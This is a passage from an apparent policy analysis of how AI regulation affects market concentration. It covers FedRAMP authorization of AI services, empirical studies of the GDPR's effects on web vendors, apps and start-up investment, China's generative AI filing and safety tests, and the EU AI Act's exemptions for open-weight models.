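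In March 2025 the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages FedRAMP, announced a new direction that led to 20x, a faster route with more automated checks. The second phase of the 20x pilot drew 14 qualifying submissions, according to FedRAMP (2026). The first services received pilot authorizations in March 2026, and six more providers had them by late April. FedRAMP's public log (FedRAMP, 2026) records the first full 20x certification at Class C, one of four new security classes, on November 2, 2026. By then, FedRAMP had renamed its authorizations "certifications".

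In August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that FedRAMP would prioritize conversational AI services for federal workers. To qualify, a service needed existing demand within the government, a place on a GSA purchasing schedule and the ability to meet the pilot's requirements within two months. The first service on FedRAMP's published list was OpenAI's ChatGPT Enterprise. These conditions favor companies that already sell a hosted product to the government, and a developer that only publishes weights has no service to submit.

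### Approval of the host

FedRAMP authorizes cloud services, not model weights, so an agency that wants an open-weight model will usually get it through a cloud company that already has authorization. The company may offer the model as a finished service, or the agency may rent computing power and install the model itself. In both cases the host holds the authorization, and the model's developer doesn't have to apply.

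This spares the developer a cost that can reach millions of dollars, but it also means the developer earns no mark of approval. FedRAMP's requirements cover the security of the service, such as protecting data and reporting incidents. A model that gives bad advice or writes insecure code can still run on a secure server. A buyer who treats the host's authorization as approval of the model makes the same mistake as a visitor who took a privacy seal to mean that a site was honest in general.

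If an authorized cloud offers both open-weight and closed models, its authorization gives a buyer no reason to prefer either kind. Open-weight models therefore avoid the disadvantage they would face in a review that only closed models could pass. The authorization benefits the cloud host instead, because agencies that want to use these models must choose among authorized clouds. In principle, this could make hosting more concentrated while making it easier for small developers to reach federal customers.

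An agency can also run a model without an outside host. Under the 2011 policy that GAO describes, a private cloud was exempt from FedRAMP if it served a single organization and was entirely within federal facilities. An agency could download an open-weight model and run it there, subject to its own security rules. It could run a closed model there only if the developer agreed to install it on the agency's machines.

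### Whether other buyers rely on it

Agencies reuse each other's reviews, though not always willingly. GAO counted 1,478 uses of FedRAMP authorizations by the 24 largest agencies in April 2023, up from 926 in July 2019. Under a 2022 law, agencies should lean toward accepting existing authorizations, but they can still ask for more. Greg Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, said "We need to trust one another" in Federal News Network's *CIO council building list of ‘top-tier’ services amid FedRAMP reforms* (2025). Nine agencies also reported using cloud services without the required authorization.

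An authorisation can also go out of date. GAO warned in a later report that agencies without robust continuous monitoring may be slower to find new weaknesses or notice intruders.

There is little public evidence that private companies, including banks and insurers, use FedRAMP to screen suppliers. They have some reason to, since the list of authorised services is public and someone else has paid for the checks. But a company that bought only from the list would exclude providers that never applied because they had no federal customers, and it would still have to test the AI model.

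## European privacy law and other measured effects of regulation on concentration

The best evidence on how a digital rule changes a market comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a privacy law that took effect on May 25, 2018. Economists have since studied its effects on websites' suppliers, mobile apps and investment in start-ups.

The GDPR covers companies in the EU and foreign companies that target people there. A company needs a legal basis, such as consent, to use someone's personal data. It should collect no more data than it needs, and people can ask to see, correct or delete what it holds. Fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual revenue, whichever is higher. No authority has to approve a product before launch, so each company works out for itself what the law requires and risks a fine if a regulator later disagrees.

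*The European Union general data protection regulation* (2025), a legal analysis, predicts that the law will favor companies that deal directly with consumers over advertising firms that reach people only through other companies' websites. Google, which most internet users already know, should then do well. Researchers have been able to test this prediction.

### Suppliers to websites

Most websites use outside companies, known as web technology vendors, for tasks such as selling advertising space, counting visitors and hosting videos. Many of these vendors handle personal data. A visitor's browser contacts each vendor when it opens the page, so researchers can see which ones a site uses.

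In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied the vendors on 27,303 websites, drawn from the 2,000 most visited sites in each EU country, the United States, Canada and the world. Their software opened each homepage as if the visitor were in France and recorded every vendor it found. They scanned the sites once just before the GDPR took effect and 13 more times by early December 2018.

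A week after the deadline, the average number of vendors per site had fallen by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4. Most of the fall came within days. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) for the whole vendor market rose by 17%, from 146 to 171. That is an increase of only 25 points in a market that looks very unconcentrated, but one or two companies already dominated some of the narrower markets.

| Market | HHI before the GDPR | Change after one week | Change after 27 weeks |
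|---|---|---|---|
| All vendors | 146 | +17.3% | +0.6% |
| Advertising | 348 | +25.3% | +6.3% |
| Hosting | 1,892 | +2.3% | −1.5% |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | +5.8% | −0.2% |
| Social media | 4,251 | +3.8% | −3.6% |

The figure of 146 is low partly because Johnson and colleagues count each of Google's products as a separate vendor. Together, those products made up 28.8% of all links between websites and vendors before the GDPR and 31.9% a week later. Counted as one company, Google alone contributes 829 points to the index before the deadline and 1,018 after it, a rise of about 190.

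Google and Facebook lost customers too, but a smaller share than their rivals did. Facebook's technology was on 49.8% of the sites before the deadline and 45.0% a week later. Sites that used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Among vendors other than Google and Facebook, the HHI fell from 46 to 43.

By the end of 2018, the number of vendors per site and the overall HHI were both back to about where they had started. But in advertising, which regulators had criticized most, sites still used 6.3% fewer vendors than before the law, and the market was still 6.3% more concentrated. The recovery elsewhere came mostly from vendors new to those sites, since sites had restored only a third of the links they cut in the first week.

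The study's main weakness is that it has no comparison group, because the GDPR also applies to foreign sites that target Europeans. It also has only one scan from before the deadline. A sudden drop within days of the deadline is hard to attribute to anything but the GDPR. The recovery is harder to interpret, because the use of vendors had already been growing by about 6% a year. Websites may also have become less cautious because regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020.

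Two later events suggest that enforcement matters, since the shift towards large vendors seems to return when websites have a new reason to take the law seriously. In the autumn of 2020, the advertising industry adopted a new system for recording visitors' consent, which led sites to review their vendors. Between August and October, the number of vendors per site fell by 7% and the HHI rose by 24 points. Around the time France's privacy regulator began enforcing stricter cookie rules in April 2021, the number of vendors fell by almost 4% and the HHI rose by 11 points to about 190, higher than its 2018 peak.

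### A larger study with a smaller effect

Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues (2022), in *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance*, followed more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after it, which let them account for existing trends. They treated Google as a single company and found that market concentration, measured by the HHI, rose by only 16 points from a base of 951, or 1.7%. Google's market share rose by 0.3 percentage points from 29.7%, which accounts for nearly all of the increase.

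Google's share rose by 1.4 percentage points in analytics and 0.4 in advertising, where companies collect a lot of personal data. But it fell by 1.1 points in video and audio players and by 0.4 in content delivery.

One reason the two studies differ on the size of the effect is that they measured different versions of the same websites. Peukert and colleagues used data collected by computers in California, while Johnson and colleagues posed as French visitors. Three months after the GDPR took effect, sites with mostly non-European audiences used 3.6 fewer vendors for EU visitors than for American ones, so the Californian data probably understate what happened in Europe. The 1.7% estimate also rests on only 37 observations over time.

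Peukert and colleagues found that even websites outside the law's reach contacted fewer third-party domains. For sites based outside the EU with non-EU audiences, the number fell by 2.2% immediately after the deadline, compared with 7.6% for European sites with European audiences. Some companies apparently found it cheaper to run one version of their site for everybody. A study that used the non-EU sites as a comparison group would therefore underestimate the law's effect, at 5.4 percentage points.

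The researchers avoid strong causal claims because other events happened around the same time. In March 2018, for example, news broke that Cambridge Analytica had misused Facebook users' data. Requests to Facebook's servers dropped after that, but dropped much more when the GDPR took effect.

The studies also seem to disagree about which websites reacted most, but they measured the reaction differently. Peukert and colleagues measured proportional changes and found that the world's 1,000 most popular sites changed little, while less popular sites made most of the cuts. Johnson and colleagues counted vendors and found that sites with larger audiences, which had more vendors to begin with, dropped more of them.

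### Where concentration did not rise

The GDPR shrank one market but created another, for tools that websites use to ask visitors for consent. *Privacy Policies and Consent Management Platforms* (2024) tracked the use of these tools on 11,819 websites in countries covered by the law. Before the law took effect, fewer than 20 tools were on the market, and one company, Iubenda, had a share of more than 40%. New competitors soon eroded its lead, and one of them, Cookiebot, had 16% of the market by the end of 2020.

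Johnson and colleagues found the opposite for privacy compliance vendors, whose HHI had risen by 57% by the end of 2018. However, their category contained only three companies, all identified before the law took effect, so it left out newcomers. Anyone measuring the effect of an AI rule could easily make the same mistake, because new developers appear often.

Some smaller markets became less concentrated in the first week, including those for customer-service chat tools and "native" advertisements, which imitate the content around them. Johnson and colleagues also cite Zhuo and others, who found that the GDPR had no effect on connections between the networks that make up the internet. Web technology vendors account for a small part of the data that flows between those networks.

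### Apps that disappeared or never appeared

A rule may also keep products from being launched, an effect that market shares don't capture. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) measures such losses in Google's Play Store, using data on 4.1 million apps between 2016 and 2019. The number of apps available fell by almost a million, or about 32%, between late 2017 and the end of 2018. The rate at which new apps entered fell by 47%.

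The apps that disappeared mostly had few users. The fall in new apps is potentially more serious because developers can't reliably predict which ones will succeed. If one new app in 100 becomes a hit, halving the number of new apps also halves the number of hits. The data came close to this pattern, with the number of successful new apps falling by more than 40%, according to NBER's *Impacts of the European Union’s Data Protection Regulations*, a summary of the research.

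Janßen and colleagues used an economic model to estimate that consumers would eventually lose 32% of the benefit they get from apps. The estimate depends on the assumption that the GDPR caused the fall in new apps.

Kollnig and Binns (2022) argued in *Response* that Google had removed many of the missing apps itself. In December 2017, Google announced that apps would have to support newer versions of Android, and it was also removing apps that collected sensitive data without a privacy policy. The Play Store lost more than 116,000 apps in one day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect, and another half a million by the end of April. Apple's store, which had always removed outdated apps, shrank by 8% before the law took effect and by only about a tenth over the quarters after it.

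Europe also provided less than 18% of the Play Store's revenue, so it would be surprising if a European law had removed a third of the store's apps worldwide. The estimate of how many apps disappeared is therefore probably much too high.

Google's clean-up is a less likely explanation for the fall in new apps, because Janßen and colleagues found that entry also roughly halved in Apple's store, where the clean-up had no direct effect. But entry started to fall before the GDPR took effect. Developers may have been preparing for the law, or the app boom may have been ending. Without a group of apps that the law didn't affect, it is hard to know how much of the fall the law caused.

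A survey of 650 German app developers provides more direct evidence. One in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven said they had decided not to launch an app they had already developed. The survey may understate the losses, since developers who had left the business couldn't take part. But neither the survey nor the app counts show a change in concentration. A store could lose a third of its apps and its HHI would barely change if few people had used the lost apps.

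### Investment in start-ups

*The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, by Jia, Jin and Wagman, compares venture capital deals in the EU with a comparison group of deals in the United States and elsewhere. The publisher's summary, INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021), reports that the monthly number of EU deals fell by 26% relative to the United States after the law took effect. The fall was 30% for companies up to three years old and about 31% for those that relied more on data. The effects were larger in the first six months than in the next six.

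A relative fall can exaggerate the loss if investors moved their money from one region to the other. Suppose each region had 100 deals a month and ten moved from Europe to the United States. European deals would fall by 10%, but by 18% relative to American deals. The researchers got similar results when they compared Europe with the rest of the world, which makes this less of a concern, although money could have moved there too.

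American investors seem to have pulled back most. Jia, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment* that the number of EU deals led by US investors fell by 21% relative to deals in US companies. The estimated fall for EU investors was 13%, but it could have been due to chance. Some Americans kept investing in European companies as junior partners of European investors, who could presumably judge the legal risks better.

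In a revised version of the paper, Jin, Leccese and colleagues (2025) also compared industries that depend heavily on data with those that don't, which helps separate the effect of the GDPR from a general slowdown in European investment. In the data-heavy industries, deals with US investors but no EU investors fell by 19% in relative terms. A young company that can't raise money is less likely to challenge a large one later, but none of these studies followed the companies long enough to measure that.

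### Why large companies gained share

Fixed compliance costs are the simplest explanation for why a rule would favor large companies, and they fit what the German app developers said about paying for legal advice and data protection officers. They do not explain why Google's share of the website market rose within a week, because hardly any vendors exited that market. The largest vendor to disappear from sites with mostly European visitors had been on only 101 of them. Johnson and colleagues attribute the rise in concentration to the websites' own choices.

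Websites can share legal responsibility when a vendor breaks the law, so they had a reason to choose vendors carefully. Peukert and colleagues point out that a site that can't tell whether a small vendor complies may drop it, or choose a large vendor with more resources to survive a legal challenge. In the week after the deadline, the HHI rose by 19% among vendors likely to use personal data but by less than 6% among the others, which fits this explanation. But websites may also have kept Google because it had the better product, since a site that has to cut advertising vendors will keep the one that earns it the most money.

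Before the GDPR took effect, economists had suggested that it would also increase concentration because people would consent more readily to companies they had heard of. Johnson and colleagues found little sign of this. The HHI rose by 25 points both on sites that used a consent tool and on sites that didn't. In any case, few sites showed visitors a list of vendors.

Dominant companies may also have interpreted the law in their own favor. The GDPR makes it riskier to share data with another company than to keep it in-house, which gives companies with many services an advantage over specialists that need to exchange data. Google and Facebook could also set terms for others. In 2018, neither joined the industry's common system for passing on visitors' consent, so websites had to send them separate signals. Most websites kept using Google and Facebook despite the extra work.

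According to Jia, Jin and colleagues, start-ups also often depended on the large platforms' plans for complying with the GDPR. Many platforms announced those plans only around the deadline, and some later changed them. The platforms could therefore interpret the law for other companies, but this evidence doesn't show how much of their gain in market share came from doing so. Regulators did not always accept the platforms' interpretation. The French regulator fined Google €100 million in December 2020 over its use of cookies.

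The size of the possible fines probably changed behavior as well. Because the maximum fine is 4% of worldwide revenue, a large company that earns 5% of its revenue in the EU risks a fine equal to 80% of its annual EU revenue, while one that earns all its revenue there risks 4%. Johnson and colleagues found that sites with a small share of EU visitors cut about twice as many vendors as sites whose visitors were mostly European. If an AI law has similar fines, foreign developers with few local customers have the strongest reason to be cautious or leave.

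### Other industries and sizes of company

Other kinds of regulation have had similar effects. Johnson and colleagues cite older research finding that advertising restrictions made the cigarette and alcohol markets more concentrated. This is probably because new brands need advertising more than famous ones. Thomas's finding that the largest US drug companies gained from regulation fits this pattern, as does Rogers's finding that looser rules for medical devices brought in more companies.

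These examples don't establish that regulation usually concentrates markets. Researchers are more likely to study an industry where they already suspect a problem, and a rule can affect companies differently. *Mapping the Empirical Evidence of the GDPR (In-)Effectiveness* (2023), a research review, concludes that small and medium-sized companies are at a growing disadvantage. Part of its evidence is the 17% rise in concentration that Johnson and colleagues found, but that rise had largely disappeared by the end of 2018 except in advertising.

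Regulation also doesn't necessarily hurt the smallest companies most. Lawmakers often exempt them, and regulators with few staff have little reason to pursue them. In a 2020 survey, 21 of the 30 data protection authorities said they didn't have enough resources. Suppose a rule costs each company $1 million a year but exempts those with revenue below $10 million. A company with revenue of $9 million pays nothing, one with $12 million pays 8.3% of its revenue, and one with $1 billion pays 0.1%. The burden is heaviest just above the threshold, so a company just below it has a reason to stop growing.

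### What carries over to AI

The GDPR provides for privacy certificates and seals, but regulators approved the first schemes only in 2022, too late for the studies of websites, apps and investment to show how buyers respond to certification. The studies do suggest that, without certification, buyers tend to stay with well-known suppliers if they are legally responsible for a supplier's mistakes and can't easily check its work. A small AI developer may therefore gain from passing a government safety review, but if only large developers can afford one, it will add to their existing advantage.

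Liability could matter as much as the cost of the review. If a law makes a bank responsible for harm caused by an AI model it bought, the bank may prefer a large closed developer that can offer compensation, even if the law costs small developers nothing. Open-weight developers would be at a particular disadvantage, since a bank that downloads a free model may have no contract with its developer and nobody to share the liability.

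Privacy law could also help open-weight models, because the GDPR made sharing data riskier and a company can run such a model on its own computers. A company that rents an open-weight model from a cloud provider still has to send its data to that provider, though. None of the studies of websites, apps or investment tested whether the GDPR helped open-weight models.

Studies of the effects of AI rules could run into the same problem that caused the dispute over Google's app clean-up. Most people get open-weight models from a few download platforms and cloud companies. If one of them removes thousands of old models in the same month that a law takes effect, the law will look more harmful than it was. A count of the remaining models would also miss the ones that developers decided not to release.

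AI customers will probably react more slowly than websites did. A website can often drop an advertising vendor by deleting some code, and many sites use several at once. Replacing an AI model takes far more work, so a business is less likely to switch in the week a rule takes effect. But if it does switch to a larger developer, it will have less reason to switch back when enforcement turns out to be weak.

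## China's registration of generative AI services

Since August 15, 2023, companies have had to pass a government review before offering most generative AI services to the public in China, whereas European privacy law let them launch products without prior approval. The *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) set out the rules, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the national internet regulator, administers them. This is the longest-running mandatory pre-launch review of generative AI.

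### Which services must file

The Interim Measures cover services that generate text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. This includes services sold through an application programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software call the model. If a service has "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", its provider must carry out a security assessment and file with the regulator.

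In practice this vague phrase seems to cover many kinds of products. *What is China's AIGC Filing?*, a guide by Sabio updated in August 2026, lists translation tools, image generators and coding assistants among those that may need to file. The guide's publisher, AppInChina, sells help with filing, so it has an interest in making the rules look broad.

Research and internal use are exempt. A bank whose staff draft contracts with a model doesn't have to file, and neither does a laboratory that never offers its model to the public. The rules also don't cover services offered only to customers outside mainland China.

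The rules don't mention open-weight models, and *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (2024) concludes that the rules do not seem to target open-source models specifically. Whoever runs a service has to file. As the rules are written, a developer can apparently publish its weights without filing, but it must file before offering the Chinese public a chatbot that uses them.

China has two procedures for generative AI services. According to Sabio, a company needs a full filing if it trains its own model, fine-tunes someone else's or installs an open-weight model on its own servers. If its app only calls a model that another company has already filed, a lighter registration with the local CAC office is enough. An app that calls an unfiled foreign model generally can't use the lighter route.

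China has therefore adopted something like the arrangement discussed earlier for medical-style approval, in which every company that hosts or modifies an open-weight model needs its own approval. A small company that downloads a free model and offers it to the public has to pay for a full review, while a competitor that rents a filed model through an API does not. The burden falls on the open-weight developer's Chinese customers rather than on the developer. This gives small companies a reason to depend on a large developer's API, which could be withdrawn.

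### What a model has to pass

The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) describes the tests. This national standard has been in force since November 2025, and *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (2026) calls it a de facto benchmark for companies that file large models.

The standard lists 31 risks. Eight concern "socialist core values" and range from inciting subversion to spreading pornography. Nine are kinds of discrimination, and twelve are commercial violations or violations of other people's rights, such as infringing copyright or exposing personal information. The last two, inaccuracy and unreliability, apply to services with stricter requirements, such as those that provide medical or financial information. The list doesn't include help with biological weapons or cyberattacks,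 which are major concerns in safety reviews elsewhere.

| Test | Smallest question bank | Smallest sample checked by hand | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers free of all 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% |
| Refusing forbidden questions | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Answering permitted questions | 500 | 300 | At most 5% refused |

A model can give 100 bad answers in a sample of 1,000 and still pass, but it fails if it refuses more than 15 of 300 permitted questions. Without the limit on refusals, a developer could pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive. The permitted questions must cover China's political system, history and ethnic groups, among other subjects, so a general-purpose model can't avoid them altogether.

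The 90% pass mark applies to the model's output before filtering, so a developer has to train the required behavior into the model. If the developer then publishes the same weights, users abroad probably get some of that behavior too, although they can retrain the model.

The standard also bars developers from using a source of training data if more than 5% of a sample from it is illegal or "unhealthy". Providers must keep a library of at least 10,000 keywords, updated every week, and update their test questions every month.

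### Provincial and national review

The Guangzhou government's guide for local applicants, *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, sets out the full filing in six steps. The company gets a form from the provincial CAC office, prepares its documents and tests its service. It then submits a safety assessment report, user agreement, blocked keywords and test questions. It also supplies test accounts, some with content filters on and some with them off.

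Provincial officials check the documents and test the model. If it fails, the company changes the model or the paperwork and applies again. If it passes, the province sends the application to the national CAC, which reviews the documents again and evaluates the technology. The CAC issues a filing number if the model passes. Otherwise, the company has to start again. The lighter registration doesn't require a safety assessment report.

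According to the Guangzhou government, both provincial and national officials can fail a model. The full filing is therefore in effect an approval process, although the word "filing" suggests that a company only has to notify the government. In 2024, ChinaTalk's *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics* noted that two leading scholars had reached essentially opposite conclusions about whether the procedure was only registration or de facto licensing. One of them, Angela Huyue Zhang, cited lawyers who had observed that many firms only had to register their security assessments with a local office.

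Providers may also need a separate filing for the underlying algorithm. Yin, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, call this a "dual filing" requirement.

Sabio says a full filing can take several months, with no guaranteed processing time. Officials in Beijing put their average at two months and credit one-on-one guidance for applicants, according to GMT8 Press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Both could be right if the official average leaves out the time a company spends preparing. Either way, filing is much faster than US trials of stents.

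Early applicants often had to guess what the regulator wanted. An employee of an AI company in Hangzhou told the Financial Times in 2024 that officials had audited the company at its office. The company failed the first time for unclear reasons and asked its peers for advice, according to an extract in Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC, part 2*. Lawyers who guided companies through the process told ChinaTalk that the procedures were poorly formalized and kept changing. Stern found that clear guidelines shortened the approval of medical devices, so the 2025 standard may have made filing easier, but nobody seems to have measured this.

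### The burden on small companies

The government has published no estimate of what a filing costs. Most of the work is a fixed cost, because a start-up needs the same 2,000 test questions and 10,000 keywords as Alibaba. The main exception is monitoring staff, whose number should match the service's scale.

The real workload may be well above the minimum. Language Log's *Government dampers on AI in the PRC* quotes a July 2024 Wall Street Journal report that companies had to prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions, plus 5,000 to 10,000 that the model would refuse. The newspaper relied on unnamed sources, and its report predates the standard, so the requirement may have fallen since.

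Auditors visited the start-ups Moonshot and 01.AI as well as ByteDance and Alibaba, according to Asia Business Daily's *What Are President Xi Jinping's Achievements?*. Local governments offset some costs. In Shanghai, companies can apply for vouchers towards computing power, training data and the use of other companies' models, under the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization's *上海市经济信息化委关于组织2026年度上海市“模塑申城”工程相关补贴申报工作的通知* (2026). The vouchers cover both API fees and private installation of a model, so they don't obviously favor closed models.

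There is no public count of companies that gave up or never applied. Agents such as AppInChina sell help with filing, which shows that some companies find filing hard to do alone, but doesn't show how many hire an agent or what they pay.

Enforcement figures suggest that many small products never filed. By July 2026, a CAC campaign had acted against more than 14,000 AI products that broke the rules, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly digest from the law firm Merits & Tree. Fewer than 1,600 services had completed a filing or registration by the end of June. But the campaign also targeted other offenses, such as poor labeling of AI-generated content, so some of the 14,000 products may have been filed or registered.

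### How many services have filed

The total has grown quickly. The 2023 figures come from Cui's *Number of generative AI services developed in China surges* (2025), the 2024 figures from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List*, and the 2025 figures from MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). The June 2026 total comes from Sabio, and the latest total from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026).

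| End of month | Full filings | Lighter registrations |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | Not reported |
| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Registrations have started to grow faster than filings. In September and October 2026, 224 apps completed a registration and 133 services completed a full filing. More companies are apparently building on models that others have filed, which the rules encourage.

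*Comparative Global AI Regulation* (2024) argued that registration showed how strict central regulation could slow innovation. It compared 546 registered models in China, 70 of them large language models, with more than 500,000 open-source models on Hugging Face. The comparison is misleading because anyone can upload a model to Hugging Face without offering a service to the public. The 546 also can't all be generative AI filings, since there were only 302 of those nine months later. Filings have since quadrupled under the same rules.

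Trivium China's *Seeking the next DeepSeek* found start-ups, internet giants, hardware makers, state laboratories and state media on the list. Beijing had more than 200 filed models by January 2026, about 30% of the national total, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide* (2026). *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* describes a few established companies in the lead, followed by many smaller ones.

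The registry's totals don't measure market concentration because they count services rather than users. An app with a thousand users counts as much as one with a hundred million. The totals are also cumulative and may include services that have closed.

### Why open-weight developers grew under the review

Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai have become some of the world's leading publishers of open weights, even though China's strict regime might have been expected to hold back open-weight developers in particular. By March 2026, developers had made more than 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on Hugging Face, according to *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China.

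One explanation is that the filing requirement applies to public services, not model weights, so a developer can release a model for download abroad while its Chinese chatbot is still under review. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the same companies also run chatbots in China. Sabio's list of filed services includes those of DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai (under its earlier name, Zhipu AI). These companies went through the review and still grew, which suggests that the burden was manageable for a company that could already afford to train a leading model.

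DeepSeek, MiniMax, 01.AI and Alibaba's cloud business helped draft the national standard that sets the tests. Their involvement doesn't show how much influence they had, but they at least knew early what the standard would require.

State support may explain why China has so many capable developers, but not why they publish their weights. Luong describes subsidies for companies that buy access to models, and offers by Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia to cut cloud providers' electricity bills by up to half. Cheaper electricity helps closed models as much as open ones.

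Price competition explains that better. Chinese consumers are less willing to pay for software, according to Luong, and prices are low. In January 2026, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5 cost $1.20 per million tokens (fragments of words), compared with $4.81 for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, although the two models scored the same on an index of benchmarks. A developer that earns little from selling access gives up less by publishing its weights, and may gain users who improve the model or build products around it.

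Foreign demand strengthens this incentive, since a developer can win users abroad without any Chinese review. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* notes that China bans Hugging Face, so much of the activity on the site presumably comes from other countries. Free downloads bring in no direct revenue, but they make an unknown company famous. Distrust in the US has not prevented this, despite government warnings about Chinese open-weight models.

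The review may also have protected Chinese developers from foreign competitors. The Interim Measures let the CAC have foreign services blocked if they don't comply. 解 and 赵 (2023) report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that two weeks before the rules took effect, a leading app store removed nearly 100 apps offering ChatGPT-related services because they lacked permits required under an earlier law. Foreign companies can still pass the review. Apple Intelligence, for example, completed a filing in July 2026.

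These explanations are hard to separate because they applied to the same companies at the same time. The scope of the rules explains why the review didn't stop developers from publishing weights, while low prices and foreign demand are more convincing reasons why they wanted to. The success of the leading companies is also weak evidence of how the review affected others, because there is no comparable Chinese market without a review and some developers may have given up before they became known.

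### Proposals to limit overseas access

China may close the gap in its rules for published weights. Officials met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss restricting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), a Reuters report published in The Straits Times on July 8. Three unnamed people described the talks, which the Ministry of Commerce led. Two said the limits under discussion covered both closed and more open models. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. The ministry and the companies did not respond to Reuters.

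A group of Chinese legal experts had discussed a more detailed plan in May. According to a summary in an official journal of the Supreme People's Court, they proposed a simple filing for basic open-source tools and a security review for more advanced ones. Under the plan, developers could not publish the most sensitive models, or could offer them only within China. The rules would apply to the weights themselves, and a developer could no longer build a foreign audience before or without a review.

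This would fit the Carnegie Endowment's (2025) argument that Beijing favors growth when it feels technologically weak and tightens control when it feels strong. If that is right, the open-weight developers grew during an unusually permissive period. However, the Carnegie Endowment was describing ideological control, while the reported motive in 2026 was national security.

Foreign businesses that have already downloaded a Chinese model could keep using it, whatever the Chinese government decides. But they might not get the next version, and businesses that rent a model from its Chinese developer could lose access.

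### What a filing number tells a buyer

Apps already on the market must display the name of the model they use and its filing or registration number, so Chinese customers can easily check whether a service has been through the process. There is little public evidence on how customers interpret the number, but the design of the review suggests that they should treat it as permission to operate, not a mark of quality.

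Every service that needs a registration number must have one to operate legally, so customers can't use the number to choose between legal services. In the earlier example, the chance of a serious flaw would be 4.3% for every service on sale. Customers may trust the market as a whole more, as Carpenter and colleagues' model of approval predicts, but no developer gains an advantage over another. The result is also pass or fail, so a model that scored 90% gets the same kind of number as one that scored 99%.

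The tests also mostly concern things a business customer doesn't need to know. A manufacturer that wants a model to read technical drawings learns almost nothing from the model's answers about Chinese history. If the manufacturer uses the model only internally, the model doesn't need a registration number.

A model's filing number is most useful to a company that wants to build a public product. If the company calls a filed model through an API, it can use the lighter registration and probably launch sooner. A filing therefore helps a developer win business customers, mainly because it saves them a review of their own.

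## The EU AI Act and the thresholds in California and New York

The European Union, California and New York, unlike China, put most duties on a model's original developer, not on the companies that host it, and do not require government approval before a model's release. All three try to spare developers that would struggle to afford compliance. The EU does this partly by exempting open-weight developers from some duties, while the two states set thresholds based on a developer's revenue and the size of its training runs.

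### Duties for model developers in the EU

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, has separate rules for AI systems, such as a program that ranks job applicants, and for the general-purpose models they are built on. As a rule of thumb, the European Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations (calculations) and it can generate language, images or video. The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not* reported that the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above that threshold and another 126 that might be.

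Stricter rules apply to models with "systemic risk", which the law presumes above 10²⁵ operations. According to interface, a European think tank, the people who drafted the EU's code of practice for these rules expect them to cover only 5 to 15 developers at any time. The table draws on the European Commission's *Article 53*, the official text as amended in July 2026, and, for the other duties, on the summary in Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024).

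| Duty | Closed model | Exempt open model | Any model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, for foreign developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Policy for complying with copyright law | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
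| Testing for systemic risks and reducing them | No | No | Yes |
| Reporting serious incidents | No | No | Yes |
| Adequate cybersecurity | No | No | Yes |

Exempt developers still have two duties, both concerning training data, because publishing a model's weights reveals little about the data used to train it. These may also be the hardest duties for a small developer to meet. Technical documentation mostly records what the developer already knows, but a copyright policy requires the developer to exclude work whose publishers have opted out, which may mean changing how it collects data.

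### Which open models are exempt

To qualify, a developer has to publish the weights along with information about the model's architecture and use. The license must let anyone use, modify and redistribute the model. The Commission allows licenses to require credit for the developer and to include proportionate safety restrictions that don't single out particular users, but not to ban commercial use or set extra conditions for companies with many users. Llama's license fails the test because of its limit of 700 million monthly users, although very few companies are large enough to be affected.

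To keep the exemption, the developer also can't charge for the model. It can sell hosting or support, as long as customers can use the model without buying them. But it loses the exemption if the model is available only on its own paid platform, or if it collects users' personal data in return for access for any purpose other than security. It also loses the exemption if it gives the model to researchers for free but charges companies. Charging companies this way is an obvious way for a small developer to recover the cost of training, so some will have to choose between the exemption and that income.

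### Open models with systemic risk

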